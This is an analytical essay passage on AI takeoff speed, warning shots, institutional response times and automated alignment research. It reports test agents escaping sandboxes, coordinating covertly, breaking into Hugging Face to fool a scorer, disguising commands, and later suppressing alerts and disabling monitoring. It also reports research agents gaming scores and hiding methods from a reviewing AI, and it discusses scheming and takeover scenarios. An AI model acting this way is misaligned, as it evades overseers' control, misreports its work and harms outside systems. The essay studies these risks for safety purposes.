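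Soares's doubts are about governments. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he describes Covid as a practice run for AI. In early 2021 he had urged people to work on pandemic policy, particularly a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In his view, a ban should have been easy compared with restraining AI, because only a handful of researchers wanted the work to continue, whereas enormous economic forces favour racing ahead with AI. Yet there was still no ban after a pandemic that had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars.

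His readers offered counterexamples, including the response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, the repair of the Y2K computer bug, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. One reader suggested that governments act when a threat could affect decision-makers personally, the harm comes at a definite moment, and they have measures ready.

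Aviation after 11 September fits that description. Everyone knew how the hijackers had taken control of the planes. Congress created a federal agency for airport security within ten weeks, and regulators made airlines reinforce their cockpit doors.

After Covid, by contrast, scientists disagreed about whether the virus had come from a laboratory, so there was no agreed reason to ban gain-of-function research. Soares's example mainly shows what governments do when the cause is in dispute. The US government did eventually pause federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, through an executive order in May 2025. That was more than five years after the pandemic began, over three times the length of an 18-month takeoff.

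A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of the counterexamples, so a government that did as well as it had on Y2K would still fail. The defender added that Soares puts more hope in companies. Another reader suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down without any new law, possibly giving safety researchers a couple of extra years. At the time, a prediction market gave only a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

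### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got out of their isolated test computers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to study why.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test.

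They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the company's safeguards or the agents' later intrusion into the company's own systems.

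OpenAI had an earlier, smaller warning, but its fix left the cause in place. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first unauthorised message during training on 12 May. A team saw some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know what it meant. They closed one known security hole and had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to erase the agents' message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. An alert on 19 July finally led to the discovery of what they had done.

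A slower takeoff should make failures smaller as well as more frequent, because people who took equally long to find a problem would be dealing with a weaker system when they found it. In this case, 68 days passed between the first message and the alert. If capability rises steadily a hundredfold during takeoff, as assumed earlier, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in 68 days of an 18-month takeoff but only 1.2 in a 60-month one.

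OpenAI then traced the cause. Training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The company had also left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. In later tests, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses could cut its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside investigators didn't check these findings.

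OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", though it can also be read more reassuringly as one company running a dangerous test without its usual protections. A reader of Cotra's account of the investigation asked why OpenAI hadn't simply kept the computers off the internet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the episode as one company's failure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) points out that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet.

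### What had changed by December

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Several things changed over the next four and a half months, and the incident contributed more to some of these changes than to others.

- OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules address specific failures in July, so the incident deserves most of the credit.
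- OpenAI also paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It had another reason to do this, because it had found that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. The company stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
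- Anthropic reported, after OpenAI's disclosure, that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. It later promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei gives the incident as one of two reasons for going more slowly, the other being that AI is speeding up AI research.
- A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in in September, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. California followed in November, and Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes its demand that a judge make the company change its practices. Both suits follow directly from the incident. California's goes further, and Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports its allegation that OpenAI admitted losing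 control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
- President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards on 29 September, which CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) connects with growing calls for tighter controls. The standards include independent audits and protection against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The promise about access closely matches what went wrong in July, but the calls for controls had other causes too, so the incident probably deserves only part of the credit.
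- Members of the House of Representatives had a bill ready within two days of the disclosure. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The incident clearly prompted its release, though two days is a short time in which to write a bill from nothing.

The incident's effect on later efforts in Congress is less clear. In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules on testing and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill at the time, but LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. The talks had stalled by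 the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by 4 December there were three serious proposals for a new federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The White House had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The incident may have contributed to both, but it came during months of rapid AI progress that gave lawmakers other reasons to act.

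But none of the three proposals had become law. The incident had revealed that there was no federal rule about reporting such failures, and Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found in September that the White House's plan for overseeing advanced models didn't add one. State laws didn't cover what had happened at Hugging Face either. Liu reports that senators at a hearing on 30 September were split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

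The incident also did not stop the release of more capable models. By 9 September OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk. The underlying problem continued. In October, according to Boone's account of the California lawsuit, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

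So far the response fits Soares's view that companies are a better hope than governments. OpenAI changed its practices within weeks and accepted costly delays, the sort of reaction that traders on the prediction market had thought unlikely. The federal government produced a voluntary agreement, a deadline for hiring auditors and several bills that have not passed. But OpenAI's reaction is evidence against the stronger claim that warning shots change little. The strength of that evidence is uncertain, because Astra's hacking abilities might have led to some of the same changes even if the agents had never touched Hugging Face.

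There may not be another warning as clear as the Hugging Face attack. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But they learned to disguise some of their commands to fool the scorer, which the investigators found in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Agents trying to fool human investigators could use similar methods, and Cotra adds that companies could paper over the problems they find.

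She wrote in August that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. At the made-up rate of 0.05 serious failures a month, the chance of another one in those six months would be about 26 percent. Slower progress would raise that chance by delaying when agents can hide this well, unless they can learn to hide without becoming much more capable.

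## Can institutions use the extra time?

Congress has been much slower than OpenAI to respond to the Hugging Face attack. A longer takeoff would give lawmakers more time, but that would make people safer only if lawmakers responded before the danger arrived. Some institutions are so slow that even ten years might not be enough.

### How long responses take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications. Companies were supposed to meet these duties from August 2026. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now have until 2 December 2027 for most such systems and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The last of these duties will therefore take effect more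 than seven years after the Act was proposed.

The Act was postponed partly because governments weren't ready. Many member states missed an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce it, as Armangau (2025) reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Until those authorities are named, nobody can officially recognise the independent firms that are supposed to check high-risk systems.

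The EU can also move quickly. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the day it entered into force, six days before the original deadline. The same regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the proposal. A ban on one practice is much simpler to apply than duties that depend on technical standards, new authorities and trained assessors in 27 countries.

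The US government moved even faster by using powers it already had. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

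International talks are the slowest. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to work out a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules.

People may not recognise a danger on the first day of takeoff. In the table, each response is assumed to start halfway through, which leaves 9 months if takeoff lasts 18 months and 60 months if it lasts ten years.

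| Response | Time taken | Done within 9 months? | Done within 60 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US withdrawal of two Anthropic models, until their return | 19 days | Yes | Yes |
| EU postponement of the high-risk duties | 8 months | Yes, just | Yes |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | About 12 months | No | Yes |
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | No | Yes |
| AI Act, from proposal to the first high-risk duties | 79 months | No | No |
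| UN talks, until countries agreed to draft a text | 13 years | No | No |

These times come from ordinary politics, and governments sometimes act much faster after a disaster. But some delays are built into the rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a Covid vaccine whose US approval meeting took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

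Rushed decisions can also be worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. So a slower takeoff might improve even the responses that institutions would have time to make in a fast one.

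### Counting the race in software

In software security, we can count some of what attackers and defenders do. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maintainers, who write a fix that every user then has to install.

AI has made the first step much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI.

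Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of the flaws, and that share has stayed steady. This is partly reassuring, because a surge in discoveries could have made each flaw more likely to lead to an attack. But if the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

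Google's security researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, but the number is also rising. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two thirds more per month. On these figures, exploitation is growing more slowly than discovery.

Fixing software flaws seems to lag furthest behind. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4 percent of the total therefore had a recorded fix. Some of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the list.

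A software fix can endanger people who are slow to install it. Greig reports that hackers are getting better at using AI to examine fixes, which can show them where the original flaw was. A hospital that takes six months to update its computers may therefore be less safe during that time than it was before the fix came out.

A slower takeoff could let the maintainers catch up. Suppose takeoff consists of six new models, each of which lets researchers find 1,000 more flaws, and maintainers can fix 100 a month. In an 18-month takeoff, a new model arrives every three months, and by the end maintainers have fixed 1,800 flaws, with 4,200 left. In a ten-year takeoff, they have 20 months for each batch and need only ten. Early access for 30 days would let them fix about 100 of each 1,000 flaws before the model's release, which would help but wouldn't replace the longer gap between models.

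The answer changes if the number of flaws researchers find depends on how long they search rather than on how many models they have. If they find 300 flaws a month and maintainers fix 100, the backlog reaches 3,600 after 18 months and 24,000 after ten years. In that case, extra time makes the backlog worse unless someone pays for more maintainers or finds a faster way to write fixes.

### Resilience and slow adoption

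*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a more hopeful account of how society could use the time. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently.

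In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and people changing how they work. Methods can improve quickly while the other two stay slow. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to learn from driving on real roads, and each round had to be safe enough before the next could begin. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think society will have time to adapt even if laboratories make very fast progress.

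They want governments to use that time to build resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and carry on. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. They prefer this to restricting who can have powerful AI, because a restriction fails everywhere at once if someone leaks a model or finds a cheap way to train one.

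Software offers some precedent for this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools were already finding flaws at a scale no human could match long before language models. The tools were free to everyone but became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to their own systems. The steady 1.4 percent fits this account. The backlog fits it less well, since finding a flaw helps the defender only once someone fixes it.

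The argument depends on the essay's explicit assumption that most danger comes from AI that organisations have adopted. The essay treats the speed of laboratory progress as not directly relevant, on the grounds that benefits and risks arise mainly when people put AI to use. The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

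Attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the later essay, and their case about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. But many defenders adopt technology slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. If a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out and a hospital needs three years to change its systems, slow adoption protects the hospital's staff from sudden job losses but leaves its computers exposed.

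Adoption may also be faster than the essay assumes. About 40 percent of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot and that these figures don't measure how many hours people spend using either. Their objection to the comparison is fair, but the speed of adoption remains uncertain.

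### Lobbying and dependence

Companies can use extra time too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). Four months later, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for most high-risk systems by about 16 months.

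Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with what technology companies and their trade associations had asked for, and several closely match. The two campaign groups also found that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million to €151 million in two years, and they warn that companies will use the delay to weaken the Act further.

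A close match doesn't prove that lobbying caused the delay, because the missing authorities were a real problem. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the final regulation cut a grace period for labelling AI-generated content from six months to three and added the ban on sexual deepfakes.

Lobbying makes each extra month less useful, but it does little to make a fast takeoff attractive. In an 18-month takeoff, the Act would not have been passed in time. The case suggests that laws are vulnerable in the years between being passed and being applied, because opponents know exactly what they want to change and the law has not yet protected anyone who might defend it.

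Dependence on AI is harder to measure. The longer people live with powerful AI, the more of their work they are likely to arrange around it, and the more disruptive it becomes to switch off a system that turns out to be dangerous. One reply is that dependence develops as slowly as other kinds of adoption. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that reorganising work takes decades, society would be only partly dependent after ten years. But hospitals and power companies would then be slow to adopt AI defences as well. Ideally, society would adopt defences quickly and everything else slowly, but a longer takeoff does not by itself make that happen.

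### If the safeguards are good but imperfect

Even successful adaptation might not last. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon considers a mostly optimistic scenario in which takeoff is smooth, experiments on roughly human-level AI teach researchers a lot about stronger systems, superintelligent AI is somewhat kind, and defensive systems stop any AI that tries to improve itself out of control. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority is in charge. Raemon guesses that most biological humans still die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

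The argument draws on Robin Hanson's work and is about selection. Digital minds are easy to copy and alter. Some will try to take as many resources as they can, and their copies will tend to do the same. This may do little harm as long as the solar system has plenty of unclaimed material. Once that runs out, the minds that took the most will have the most power, and those that spent resources protecting humans will have less.

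Greedy AI systems can become the majority with only a small advantage in growth. If they start as 1 percent of all AI systems and their numbers grow 10 percent a year faster than the others', they make up half the total after about 48 years. If their numbers grow 100 percent a year faster, it takes less than seven years. Raemon adds that digital minds may think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so a single year could contain many generations.

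Kinder AI systems might foresee this and agree to prevent it. Raemon thinks they probably could, and counts that as a solution, but only if they act while they are still strong enough to enforce the agreement.

One commenter objected that nobody watching the first steam engines in 1712 could have planned a safe path to nuclear weapons and the internet, and that a drastic attempt would probably have made things worse. The commenter added that a permanent safeguard against greedy AI would need enormous power, and worried about who might hold it. Raemon agreed that people can't plan the whole path, but thought they could still rule some paths out. Another commenter suggested that if defending a region of space is easy enough, humans might keep the Earth even if they lose the rest of the universe.

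Raemon admits to being very uncertain, and the argument depends on greedy systems gaining an advantage that others can't remove. Human societies do restrain people who would profit from theft, though Raemon points out that empires have often taken what they wanted from weaker peoples. The argument implies that years of patching and regulation are valuable mainly if they lead to much better alignment before greedy systems become dominant, not that a faster takeoff would be better.

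Views on superintelligence also affect which kinds of resilience people would build. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some measures, such as releasing open models, that they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. They are willing to pursue these measures cautiously because they regard superintelligence as an incoherent idea. Someone who takes Raemon's argument seriously would instead use the time for incident reporting and early warning, which help whichever view is right.

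### What more time can buy

A single authority with existing powers can take useful action within months, such as demanding early access to a model, restricting a release or ordering one company to change a practice. An 18-month takeoff allows time for several such decisions, so a ten-year takeoff would mainly add better judgment and more chances to reverse mistakes.

Broad laws and the defence of ordinary organisations take years, so they gain most from a takeoff of ten years instead of 18 months. But much of this work can start earlier. Before takeoff begins, a government can name its authorities, train assessors, draft emergency powers and change a rule that requires 15 days' notice for a meeting. Where early preparation is possible, it provides much the same benefit as a longer takeoff.

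Other obstacles would remain no matter how long takeoff lasted. The autonomous weapons talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and ABC News notes that any one of them can block an agreement. Another decade wouldn't change that rule, but willing countries could negotiate elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of investment in resilience in the United States on a political system with too many points where someone can block a decision. Software maintainers need money and staff. Raemon's problem requires a solution to alignment, and extra time will help with that only if research succeeds.

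## Can AI systems do the safety work in time?

AI systems may end up doing most of the research needed to solve alignment. A leading proposal is bootstrapping, in which each generation of AI helps people align and test the next one. A slower takeoff would give each generation more time to do this before a much stronger one arrived.

### What bootstrapping requires

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems might do the safety work. Many copies of one AI work with human researchers on ways to align its successor. Together they estimate the chance that the successor is scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the chance looks low enough, the developer deploys the successor, which joins the team studying the next AI. People hand over more of the research each time.

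The first AI has to be good enough at research to help but not already scheming. The steps between generations have to be small enough for the weaker AI to solve the problems that the stronger one brings. People also need a way to check the work, because if it wrongly cleared an untrustworthy AI, that AI would help examine the next one.

Smaller steps mean more handovers, so they are safer only if each handover becomes much less risky. With ten steps and a 5 percent chance of a serious mistake at each, the chance of at least one mistake is 40 percent. If the developer instead takes twenty steps of half the size, the total falls to 18 percent if the chance of a mistake at each step drops to 1 percent, but rises to 56 percent if it drops only to 4 percent. A slower takeoff gives people longer to check each step, though it doesn't make the steps smaller.

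### The window in which AI can help

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a race between two feedback loops. One is recursive self-improvement. In the other, AI that is safe to use helps people make the next AI safe, measure its risks and hold back development when necessary. If only the first loop speeds up and nobody restrains it, he expects AI to become too capable to control.

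Carlsmith thinks there may be a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI could improve safety enormously but couldn't take over, given people's defences against it. How long AI stays in that range depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose again that capability rises a hundredfold at a steady percentage rate, and that AI must be four times as capable to take over as it must be to become very useful for safety. AI then spends about 30 percent of takeoff in that range, or about five months of an 18-month takeoff and 18 months of a 60-month one.

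People could also widen the window by using AI to help secure computer networks, watch for AI systems that have escaped, and design ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement. If better defences doubled the capability that AI needs to take over, the window would grow by nearly three months in the shorter takeoff and nine in the longer one.

Carlsmith isn't sure there will be a window in which AI can do valuable safety research but can't yet take over. AI may also seek power, sabotaging safety research while doing capability research honestly. He contrasts his view with that of MIRI's leaders, who thought in early 2024 that people should first enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter humans. On their view, extra months during takeoff are worth much less than a long pause beforehand.

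### Handing over the work

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has argued that AI could do a lot of safety work in a short time. He imagines AI systems that are better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, but not much more capable than that requires. They are trustworthy, meaning they try hard to do what the developer wants even on open-ended work that is difficult to check. The developer hands safety research over to them, devoting a fifth of its resources to it and the rest to making AI more capable.

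Greenblatt guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that these systems would do 3 million researcher-years of work a year, and that each copy would work 50 times as fast as a person. That comes to 60,000 copies, of which 12,000 would work on safety. Those 12,000 could do in two months what the same number of top experts would do in eight years, and in six months what the experts would do in 25. The systems might also advise the company to spend more on safety or to slow down. He argues that from that point, things are likely to go wrong only if takeoff is very fast or alignment is very hard.

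A critic who debated Greenblatt objected that his argument assumes what it needs to show, because it starts with AI that people have already aligned. The critic also expected each advance in AI to help capability research at least as much as safety research, whatever the pace of progress. Greenblatt accepted that such trustworthy systems might never exist, and put the chance that AI at this level would scheme by default at about 40 percent. But if his argument is right, people only have to align AI of roughly human ability, and that AI can do the remaining alignment work.

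### Labour and months

Greenblatt's figures measure labour, and a fast takeoff could supply an enormous amount of it. But it would leave few months for the work, and some experiments have to run one after another because researchers need one result before they can design the next test. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that the time available still matters even if AI does most or all of the alignment work.

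The table counts the rounds of experiments that Greenblatt's 12,000 copies would complete during takeoff if their number and speed didn't change and each round needed six months of thought at human speed, followed by a month of running time. The copies would do the thinking in less than four days, but thinking faster wouldn't shorten the running time.

| Length of takeoff | AI safety labour, in researcher-years | Rounds with AI researchers | Rounds with human researchers |
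|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 18 months | 900,000 | 16 | 2 |
| 60 months | 3,000,000 | 53 | 8 |

In the 6-month takeoff, the AI systems do 300,000 researcher-years of labour but complete fewer rounds than human researchers do in the 60-month takeoff. Making the systems ten times faster again wouldn't add a sixth round. In the longest takeoff, they do ten times as much labour and complete about ten times as many rounds.

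The example matters less if theory can solve most of the problem. Greenblatt points out that AI could work on purely conceptual questions for a very long time without much computing power for experiments. The example matters more if the worst failures appear only after a system has run for weeks. So people who disagree about whether six months is enough may really disagree about how much of alignment can be solved by theory and how much requires long experiments.

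### Why safety research may fall behind

Bowkis and colleagues think capability research is easier to automate than alignment research because it is easier to score. Capability researchers train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would turn against people if it could, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply.

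People can misjudge such questions in consistent ways. As with Wentworth's hidden faults, an AI that learns from human approval will keep making the mistakes people miss. It may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, it might put a test for scheming in a file with "scheming test" in its name, which would let the model being tested recognize the test.

Combining several pieces of evidence is also difficult. Suppose a scheming AI has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five tests. Its chance of passing all five is about 0.03 percent if the tests fail independently, but could be as high as 20 percent if they share one flaw. Copies of one AI are likely to make the same mistakes because they have the same training, so a thousand of their studies may provide much less evidence than a thousand by separate human teams.

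Bowkis and colleagues worry that even well-meaning AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment, and that the developer would then deploy a dangerous system. More labour doesn't solve this, and it could make it worse by giving people many studies they can't check.

### How much AI speeds up capability research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

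The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the team observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

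Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes partly from training models on more chips, so doubling it through better methods alone means improving those methods two to three times as fast. That takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings her very uncertain estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

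If safety research depends as much on experiments as on labour, ten times the labour would speed it up by only about 3.2 times. METR's assessment measured progress in capability, so it doesn't show whether AI is speeding up safety research by even that much.

### Choosing better experiments

AI could partly get around this limit by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill on eight open-ended research tasks, including one on making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran one experiment at a time on a single chip. Each run had 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the AI's results were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

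Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months over the whole period.

Because the experiments ran one at a time, this kind of efficiency saves months as well as labour. In the earlier example, AI researchers with a 2.3-fold advantage could cut each round's running time from a month to 13 days and complete ten rounds instead of five in a six-month takeoff.

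But the tasks came with a quick, reliable score, which safety researchers often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of them without telling the AI how they would score its work. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the AI because the experts knew how their work would be scored.

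An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, lost about the same proportion. This suggests that AI may improve as quickly on unscored work as on scored work, but from a lower starting point. If efficiency doubles every three months, losing half of it puts AI about three months behind on unscored work. A steady three-month lag is a much milder problem than a widening gap, but it is more than half of the five-month window in an 18-month takeoff.

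The models were also less careful than the best human experts about ruling out chance. The experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A safety researcher with this habit could easily mistake a lucky result for a working fix.

### Letting AI do alignment research

AI has already done well on alignment problems that have a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, which resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier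 methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The success carried over only partly. The researchers tried two methods on mathematics and coding data. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct.

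Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced all ten, including on tests the agents had never seen. For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours proposing a method, and the agents surpassed the best human idea after about six hours on average. The agents could make well over a hundred attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison mostly shows the value of making many inexpensive attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

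Chen and colleagues also tried one step of bootstrapping, in which they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 approaches and raised the early Opus's score on an automated behaviour test to 65 percent. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is encouraging, but the early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and people had chosen which ten failures to fix and how to measure them.

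The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same work to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases they tried to hide a forbidden method from the AI that reviewed their plans. Monitoring caught these, though Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Time could become a bigger obstacle than cheating. Each method in the main experiments took about 30 minutes to train, so an agent could fit at most 96 training runs into its 48-hour limit. But some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each experiment takes a week, an 18-month takeoff allows 78 experiments in sequence, and a 60-month takeoff allows about 260. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will keep improving but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

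Human guidance seems to matter less once someone has decided what to measure. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from, the agents did no better than those that chose their own. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that create new tests, found that people were still pivotal in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at locating cheating. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If people have to do much of that work, it will take months even when AI can do everything else in days.

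### Which months are worth most?

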